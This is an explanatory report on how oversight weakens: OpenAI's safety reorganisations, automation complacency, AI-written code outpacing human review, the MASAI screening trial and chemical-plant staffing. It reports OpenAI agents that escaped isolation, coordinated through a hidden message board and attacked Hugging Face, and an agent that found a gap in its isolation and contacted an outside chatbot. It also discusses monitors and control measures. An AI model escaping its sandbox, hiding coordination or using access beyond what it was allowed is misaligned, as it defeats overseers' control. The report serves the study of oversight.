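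OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article that day.

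The two accounts agree that different senior people now lead the work on different dangers, and that Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from its rival Anthropic in February, no longer leads all of it. Scandinaro stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether people who work on separate dangers and share a boss two levels up are still one team, which depends partly on how one defines a team. OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, so the arrangement may not have been new.

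Specialists who each assess one subject could miss a danger that spans two. For example, a model that is fairly good at both hacking and biology might be able to break into a laboratory's computers and use what it finds there, yet the cyber and biology specialists could each judge it acceptable. Previously, one person had the specific job of combining those judgements. That job now presumably belongs to Jain, who also has to run the rest of safety. This resembles the mergers at Uber and in the Washington tower.

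### From months of testing to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut pre-release safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices were still "really rigorous" and that talk of reduced testing was not very fair. That week it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that this was not a frontier model, its term for the most capable models. It had also released Deep Research, a research tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which described it as a frontier model.

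A few days of testing can be better than months if more of it is automated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, distinguishes automated tests, which every covered model must undergo, from slower "deep dives" that may involve human experts. Automated tests can cover thousands of cases overnight, but they mostly check for known dangers, and an expert who spends two months with a model is more likely to find a new one. When OpenAI updated the policy in April 2025, it lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous testing. According to a former safety researcher, it also dropped, without announcing it, an earlier promise to test versions of a model trained specifically for dangerous tasks. These changes, like the shorter schedule, suggest that testing had become narrower in some respects, though nobody has shown that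 this led to a harmful release.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known safety failure at OpenAI involved models it had not released. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and one another broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's change of corporate structure, has compiled a timeline, much of it from OpenAI's disclosures.

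The agents had been leaving each other messages on an improvised board since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. About a week afterwards, once Hugging Face had made the attack public, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Software that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests.

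The reported end of Preparedness came at the end of July, too late to have caused what happened in May and June. The merger of safety with research, which *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July, also came too late. The earlier reorganisations could have contributed, for instance if experienced people who would have recognised the message board had left, but the only evidence for that is the sequence of events.

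Staff saw the warnings, but they misread one and decided that another did not justify stopping the test. More staff of the same kind might have made the same judgement, since they would have had the same information and the same test to finish. Someone whose only job was to find out what the agents were doing, and who could stop the test without having to explain the decision to its managers, would have had a better chance of recognising the problem and stopping the test. It is unclear whether any of the staff who responded on 27 June had such a role.

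### Inside the product team or apart from it?

Companies argue that safety staff do better work when they sit with the people who build the product. In The Next Web's fair version of the argument, a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", while people in a product team know what is about to change and can fix problems early. An outsider may hear about a design only when it is finished and expensive to change.

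An example with invented figures illustrates the tradeoff between placing specialists inside product teams and keeping them in a separate team. If ten dangerous problems arise in a year, the specialists inside product teams might notice nine. But because they work for managers with a deadline, they push hard on only half of those, so the company properly confronts four or five. A separate team might notice six and push hard on nearly all of them, which is a little better. If the specialists inside product teams pushed hard nearly every time, they would do much better than the separate team, because they notice more problems.

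The best arrangement is probably to have specialists sit with the product teams but report to someone outside those teams, who decides their pay and promotion. OpenAI's August statement describes a similar arrangement, in which subject leaders report to a head of safety. The weak point may be whom the head of safety reports to. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that the departing head's successor would run both research and safety. OpenAI didn't say in its statement whom Jain reports to. If it is an executive who also has to deliver new models, the safety staff are separate from the researchers but share a boss who depends on the researchers' schedule.

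The strongest evidence for OpenAI's side is that it slowed down in August, after the reorganisation. It found preliminary signs that a coming model called Astra might reach "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. These delays must have been expensive, and a company that ignored its safety staff would have been unlikely to accept them. But the pause came a few weeks after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, and politicians were demanding answers. A costly delay made without outside scrutiny would be stronger evidence.

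### Who can delay a release

Under OpenAI's written policy, its safety staff cannot block a launch. A committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The policy states that the group can't "filibuster". The chief executive's office also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair. The group isn't an independent safety function by the usual definition, because its members depend for their seats on the person whose launch they might need to oppose.

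The board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Since OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company, and agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow the committee to halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. Its requests for more data had also held up a model on other occasions.

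This is better evidence than an organisation chart because it shows the committee using its power. It is unclear which models the committee delayed, or for how long. Not For Private Gain also points out that the committee's members are part-time directors and that there is no public sign that they have staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. Part-time directors without staff have to rely on what the company tells them, so their judgement would depend heavily on the judgement they are supposed to check. It isn't known whether anybody told the committee about the message board before July.

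OpenAI may face clearer legal consequences for breaking the weaker of its two safety policies. The stricter one, the Preparedness Framework, gives the advisory group its role and requires safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models. In May 2026 OpenAI published the other, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and EU law. It applies to models the company has released, and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first policy and notes that breaking it could bring penalties under Californian law.

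### What OpenAI has added since

OpenAI has also built new safeguards, mostly software and procedures. Since August it has required automated monitoring of all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the training or test.

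Under that rule, staff would need a reason to continue a test after an alarm, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. The rule places no burden on OpenAI when no alarm sounds, and it doesn't depend on a junior employee winning an argument with a senior one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further changes. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Models are trained without an internet connection. A central system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

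Most of the delay in responding to an incident on 20 September came from human deliberation. An agent in training had found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the work. The response was still far better than in the Hugging Face case, where warnings had gone unrecognised for weeks, and OpenAI went on to halt training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. But if the alert was in the most serious category, the 30-minute rule should have led to a pause about two hours earlier. A switch that works in 35 seconds instead of several minutes makes little difference to a delay of that length.

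The monitors also cost money to run. OpenAI estimates that they use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity they check. That expense is large and visible, so a manager may one day be tempted to cut it, like the second operator's salary at the chemical plant, with no union to oppose the cut.

OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI paused in August. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The idea is good, and a written argument at least gives other people a chance to find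 its flaws. But OpenAI mainly has to convince its own managers, whereas nuclear operators and aircraft makers have to produce similar documents for regulators.

### Outside assessors

Outsiders can do some of the checking that a company's own staff find awkward. Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work within their organizations with access similar to an employee's.

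Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged this first. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study or test AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller, six-week project to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and equipment, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

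Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may still make the models safer, but it isn't an outside check in the way a critical public report would be.

METR's role is closer to an outside check. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to study the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Under the plan, METR will look for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR recently helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed to repeat the exercise.

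But the assessors depend on OpenAI for access. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on each request to see more. Transluce hopes for a larger project in 2027, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both assessors are allowed to tell the public when such restrictions have affected their conclusions, which is valuable because readers who know something is missing can at least be suspicious.

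Time is another limit. Six people working for four months do two person-years of work, which is a lot for an investigation but very little for a safety department. Assessors also won't notice changes made after they leave. Neither Apollo's nor Transluce's published terms include any power to delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the idea may "not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A company that used visiting assessors in place of its own safety staff would lose people who are there every day and have temporary visitors who write a report.

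Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on such a model. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. The committee has the authority to act on them but may have no staff to read them.

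## When reviewers remain but stop checking

Reviewers can keep their jobs but stop checking because the system nearly always works, because they have too much to review, or because they no longer know enough to judge what they see. Uber's supervisors, for instance, had cabin video of their test drivers but seldom watched it. Oversight can disappear this way without the kind of cuts and reorganisations that X and OpenAI made to their safety teams, and the loss does not appear on an organisation chart.

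### Complacency can start within 20 minutes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a classic experiment in which 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied.

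People watched for malfunctions very well when that was their only task, however reliable the routine was. So complacency in this experiment depended on having other work to do, as most reviewers do.

Real failures may be much rarer than in that simulation. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, except among those with a single complex task, who detected it equally well at both times.

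A short period of manual work can help people notice automation failures. Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) found that people rarely noticed failures during their first 40 minutes with automation. Some groups then did the job themselves for ten minutes and caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed. The sessions were too short to show how years of successful automation affect a reviewer's attention.

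### Twice the changes, half the time

Software is currently the main field where reviewers have too much to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

The best evidence on what happens to review comes from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers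 grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a month to check 40 changes, or 30 minutes for each. If the number of changes doubles to 80, each gets 15 minutes. The company's median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the reviewer's time per line would fall from 51 seconds to 15.

A reviewer in this position can read every change faster, or read some carefully and approve the rest with little or no checking. The company's records look more consistent with the second approach.

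| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The total number of changes had tripled, so the number with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

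A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Some reviewers clearly still paid attention, since changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments than similar unlabelled changes and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval.

Bodkin and colleagues found that reviews also became less detailed in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, people kept reviewing about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Comments on AI-assisted changes fell further. A manager who tracked only the review rate would have missed this. The fall may be partly harmless, for instance if software now catches the small mistakes that people used to comment on. Evidence from inside the AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Daniel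 Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Why undone changes are a limited test

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if the company's reviewers had let through a lot of bad code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

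The company's code showed no sudden drop in quality after people stopped reviewing a large share of the changes, which is evidence against alarm. Perhaps the old reviews rarely caught the kind of mistake that leads to a revert, or the automated reviewers now catch it. Either way, the company may have been right to save its reviewers' time.

But developers revert a change only if they notice the problem and decide that undoing the change is the best repair. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet causes no revert, and neither does working code that the next developer can't understand. Developers may also patch a fault instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They had no data on outages or other incidents.

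The period was also too short to assess the risk of rare disasters, just as a few years without a fire would be little evidence that the staffing cut at the hypothetical chemical plant was safe.

### Skills that nobody practises

Decades before AI wrote software, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator still has to check that the automation is working, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't. Bainbridge also warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder (quoted in Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

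As automation improves, operators step in less often and get less practice, and the situations that do require them are likely to be stranger. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. An expert who has only watched for two years may start to perform like a beginner, and the decline will first show in an emergency.

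Software reviewers face the same problem, because developers learn how a system works partly by reading colleagues' code. If they read less of it this year, they will be worse at judging it next year, even if they have more time then.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, so the study can't establish that the doctors lost skill.

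Some regulators require regular practice without waiting for proof that it is needed. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Aviation has been less strict about manual flying. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to give pilots more practice, but three years later government auditors found that the agency could not easily determine how often pilots flew by hand.

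### How a better checker can leave weaker staff

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how skill can fade even in a well-run organisation. In the model, people look for a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker. They have three sources of evidence: what an untrained person would see, their own skill and the checker's output. Each source has a score, and the scores add up:

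d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here 0.25 is the untrained person's score, K is the skill staff have built up, and G is the checker's contribution. The total, d′², measures how well people and the checker together can tell errors from good work. If they wrongly flag one good item in 20, they catch half the errors when the total is 2.7 and 90 per cent when it is 8.6.

Extra skill helps less when the checker is already good. Raising skill (K) from 0.48 to 1.48 lifts detection from 53 to 64 per cent with a weak checker (G = 2.25), but only from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent with a strong one (G = 16). Skill fades without practice and training, which cost money, so an organisation with a strong checker has less reason to pay for them.

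Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each organisation uses its checker for a long time, and then the checker stops working.

| Checker | Skill the staff keep (K) | Errors caught with the checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

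These numbers come from invented settings, and a "period" could be a week or a year, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in a real company. The model also assumes that human skill and the checker can largely replace each other. If skilled people get more out of a good checker than beginners do, the organisation has more reason to keep its people in practice.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, point out that the usual business case for automation leaves out the loss of unwritten knowledge. In Gan and Gan's simulation, by contrast, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error, but still lets it happen.

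On average, the strong checker is the better choice. Over a long run that includes interruptions, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses more, 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. The strong checker is therefore the worse choice only if errors during an interruption are especially common or harmful, as they might be if an attacker caused the interruption.

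Retraining staff after the checker fails may be too late. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to work safely without the checker, they lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If they start at 1, their skill levels over those four periods are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. To stay at or above 1 throughout, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37.

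The organisation has cheaper options than keeping everyone in practice. It could stop approving changes until the checker works again, or tell staff to flag anything doubtful. In the simulation, accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of good items instead of 5 per cent raises worst-case detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. But both remedies require somebody to notice that the checker has failed, and staff may go on trusting it if it keeps running but misses a new kind of error.

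### Drift without a rebellious AI

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI developer could lose control of its own software in this way. The paper, written by outside safety specialists, concerns Google's AI laboratory, but most of the account could apply to any company that relies on AI for programming.

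Teams first give the AI low-risk jobs such as writing tests and documentation. It does them well, so they give it more freedom and check it less. They then hand over tasks that senior engineers used to do, at first with close supervision and later with little. Eventually the AI writes most of the new software or runs large parts of the company's research. By then staff may not understand the system well enough to recognise that something has gone wrong, or to fix it.

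All of this can happen without the AI having bad aims, because ordinary mistakes are enough once nobody can recognise them. The reviewers consider the sequence highly plausible without strong countermeasures, but they inferred it from a risk analysis and did not observe it at Google.

Each step in this sequence relies on a record the AI earned under closer supervision than it is about to get, like the shuttle buses' clean record with attendants on board. A team could avoid this problem by logging engineers' corrections and judging the AI on its work before those corrections.

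### Can automated reviewers replace human ones?

Perhaps people don't need to check the code at all. An automated reviewer can read every line of every change without getting bored. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that in the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The steady revert rate at He and colleagues' company is further evidence that automated review can work.

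The danger is that the reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. If both learned from the same examples, an insecure pattern that looks normal to one may look normal to the other. In Ghanem's notation, b is the chance that the writer makes a certain kind of mistake in a given situation, and t is the chance that the reviewer would miss it. The chance that a mistake gets past both is then:

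average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the writer and the reviewer tend to fail in the same situations. A company can measure this by comparing how often the reviewer misses the writer's mistakes with how often it misses similar mistakes from elsewhere. Suppose the writer makes 50 mistakes, and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of mistakes planted by other people. If their failures were independent, about five of the 50 would get through. If the reviewer instead misses 40 per cent of the writer's mistakes, 20 get through, four times as many.

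Buying the AI reviewer from another company may not be enough to prevent shared mistakes, because AI models from different companies often learn from the same public code. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Nobody has measured whether AIs that write, defend and attack the same software all fail together. Human programmers share blind spots too. In a 1980s experiment, 27 programs that people wrote separately failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

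Other kinds of checking are more independent. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs to see if it crashes, doesn't rely on what a language model has learned about normal code. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error. For the faults they cover, these tools may well be better than a tired human reviewer. But they test software against what somebody asked for, and if the request was wrong, the software can pass every test and still do harm. Ghanem therefore argues that people should keep responsibility for deciding what the software is meant to do, and the authority to stop it.

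A human reviewer who reads the automated review first can also lose independence, much like a nurse who hears a colleague read out a dose and is then asked if it is right. To get an independent second opinion, a company could hide the automated verdict, at least on a sample of changes, until the human reviewer has recorded their own.

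## Testing a staffing cut before making it permanent

Hiding the automated verdict from some human reviewers would be a small experiment. Swedish researchers have run a much larger one in breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need only one reader.

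### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and on riskier scans they could turn on marks showing suspicious spots after first looking without them.

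A computer assigned each woman to a group after her scan, so neither she nor the staff who took the images could influence the assignment. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but they rolled a die before each session to choose it.

| | AI, one or two readers | No AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
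| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives (women called back who turned out not to have cancer).

Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings, including some that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports a rate 12 per cent lower with AI, but the data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more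 than 20 per cent, so it passed narrowly. The news site ecancer reported that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12 per cent, which the trial does not establish.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the trial found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless.

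The trial removed the second radiologist and added AI at the same time, so its results don't show that the second radiologist was useless. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an earlier analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. AI more than made up for losing those detections. The second readers in this region could also see the first reader's verdict, so the two readings were not independent. A programme whose second readers work independently might lose more by cutting them.

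The trial also kept the second reader for the scans most likely to show cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 scans that scored 10, compared with about one in 5,000 that scored 7 or less.

### Why few other industries can copy it

MASAI compared both arrangements at once, on groups that differed only by chance, whereas an accident-free record covers only the arrangement with the second person. Most serious mistakes also came to light eventually, because a missed cancer that grows usually leads to a diagnosis. There were enough of these mistakes to count, about 175 interval cancers in all.

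At the invented chemical plant, the chance of a serious tank fire with two operators was 0.2 per cent a year, close to the rate of interval cancers per woman. A trial as large as MASAI would therefore need about 100,000 years of operation, or 1,000 plants running for a century. No regulator would allow such a trial, because about 200 fires would occur during it.

Even a good trial can go out of date, because radiologists' behaviour and the software can both change. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead radiologists to rely too much on AI, and MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of an AI reader gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent for the older one. The next change might not be an improvement. The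 MASAI researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could test new versions on scans with known outcomes.

### What to measure when accidents are too rare

If a plant can't judge a staffing cut by counting fires, it can count the mistakes that might lead to one. It should first list everything the second operator does and every problem they caught that anyone can remember or find in the logs. The people doing the job now are the best source. The plant then needs to find and test another way to do each task.

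| What the second operator does | Possible replacement | Test before the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Reads back tank numbers | Interlock on full tanks | Try to open a valve into a full tank |
| Answers the phone | Another office takes the calls | Redirect the calls for a month |
| Closes a distant valve in a fire | Remote-controlled valve | Time a drill with one operator |
| Notices that a colleague is exhausted | Limits on overtime, a call from the supervisor | Check the rota and the call log |

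The plant can then run with one operator while the second sits in the room, records every mistake and speaks only to prevent danger. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar test, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI read scans alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. The researchers could compare different combinations of readers while every patient still had both radiologists. One radiologist with AI did about as well as two radiologists, according to the trade publication AuntMinnie.

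Suppose the invented plant tries this for 2,000 transfers. The first operator enters 40 wrong tank numbers while the second no longer takes calls. The silent colleague, who relies heavily on the first operator's judgement, notices only 18 of them, so the plant also has to check every entry against the written order afterwards. Under the old arrangement, 11 wrong numbers would have gone uncorrected. The plant can easily detect a rise from 11 to 40 in 2,000 transfers, but not the resulting change in the number of fires.

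If wrong numbers were the only cause of fires, the risk would rise about 3.6-fold. The cut stops paying for itself only at a sixfold rise, so on this evidence alone the plant might go ahead.

A silent trial has two weaknesses. The first operator knows the second is there, and may be more or less careful as a result. The second operator's job may depend on how many mistakes they write down, so somebody with no stake in the result should judge how serious each one was, ideally from recordings.

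A few quiet months also provide little evidence about emergencies, so the plant needs to stage some. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes research at a Finnish nuclear plant and a Norwegian simulator laboratory that compared different crew sizes in five emergencies. Larger crews did better with conventional controls, where operators had to piece information together themselves. With advanced computer displays, an extra person seemed to add little. But the advanced displays increased workload, especially for smaller crews, so those crews may have had less spare capacity. The European pilot experiments did not include such a comparison with a full crew.

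### Removing the role in stages, with a way back

After the plant has fixed the problems the tests revealed, it can remove the second operator from quiet day shifts first, keeping that person on site doing other work. It can then do the same on nights, and finally during startups. The plant could also choose at random which shifts run with one operator, so that managers can't pick only the easy ones. Success on quiet shifts is weak evidence that one operator can handle a startup, so each stage needs its own test.

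The plant should decide in advance what would make it bring the second operator back, because by the time a problem appears, the savings will be in the budget and managers will have a reason to explain the problem away. In MASAI, the researchers could halt the trial if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. They checked this after 80,000 women and had a preliminary answer a week after extracting the data. They also watched throughout for a fall in the number of women called back.

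That limit was meant to prevent a disastrous drop in cancer detection and was too loose to catch an ordinary one. If AI had contributed nothing and single reading had missed another 0.44 cancers per 1,000, the detection rate would have fallen to about 4.6 per 1,000 and the trial would have continued.

Suppose the plant sends its phone calls elsewhere, improves the checks on tank numbers and expects uncorrected errors to stay at 5.5 per 1,000 transfers. It agrees to restore the second operator if it finds 12 or more uncorrected errors in the first 1,000 transfers. If the rate is unchanged, the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent. If the rate has risen to 20, the plant will almost certainly find at least 12 errors. But if it has doubled to 11, the chance of finding that many is only about 42 per cent, so the plant should keep counting well beyond the first 1,000 transfers.

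The company also has to be able to reverse the cut in practice. An operator who has left the company, or hasn't run the process for a year, can't return to the role at short notice. Someone other than the manager who made the saving should have the authority to apply the rule. Reviews at BP's Texas City refinery recommended a second operator for startups, but managers didn't act on them.

### The British method for chemical plants

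Brabazon and Conlin developed their method for HSE, the British safety regulator, which had noticed chemical sites cutting their operating teams. It tests whether a given team could detect a dangerous event, work out what was wrong and make the plant safe in time. The method doesn't calculate the right number of people. A plant that fails the test can add staff, move tasks or improve its equipment.

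The assessors choose several emergencies, including the worst, and take each through eight trees of mostly yes-or-no questions.

| Opening question | What can lead to a fail |
|---|---|
| Is somebody always in the control room? | An alarm may not reach an operator who is out |
| Does the operator have to leave the console? | An alarm may not reach them there |
| What else does the operator do while monitoring? | They miss an alarm and can't recover in time |
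| Do they need more information to find the fault? | It is missing or wrong, and there is no other way in time |
| Do they need to call for help? | The phone or radio fails, or the helper is held up |
| Who carries out the recovery? | They can't reach the controls and finish in time |
| Do they need to talk to staff out on the plant? | The link fails and there is no reliable backup |
| What else must they do during the recovery? | There isn't enough time to do everything |

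Suppose the lone operator at the invented plant sometimes leaves the control room for 12 minutes, and a tank can overflow in 10. The next question in the tree is how an alarm would reach the operator. The plant relies on a pager, which can fail because there is no signal behind the tanks. The pager has no backup, so the plant fails the test. A loud siren might fix that without a second operator.

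The trees can also reveal a task that nobody had recognised. At one trial site, an operator ran a unit alone and was sometimes out on the plant. The assessors asked what would happen if a contractor caused a toxic gas leak and ran to an empty control room to report it. Contractors were supposed to call site security, and two who were asked knew this, but the site's staff still decided to put up a notice and add the question to their weekly checks.

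The second part of the method uses eleven ladders to rate matters such as fatigue, training and teamwork. Each ladder rises from poor practice to best practice, with a line between unacceptable and acceptable. Assessors start at the bottom and stop at the first rung the plant doesn't fully meet. On the teamwork ladder, a plant falls below the line if its emergency help comes from people on call who are assumed to arrive in time, or from people who can come only when another part of the site can spare them.

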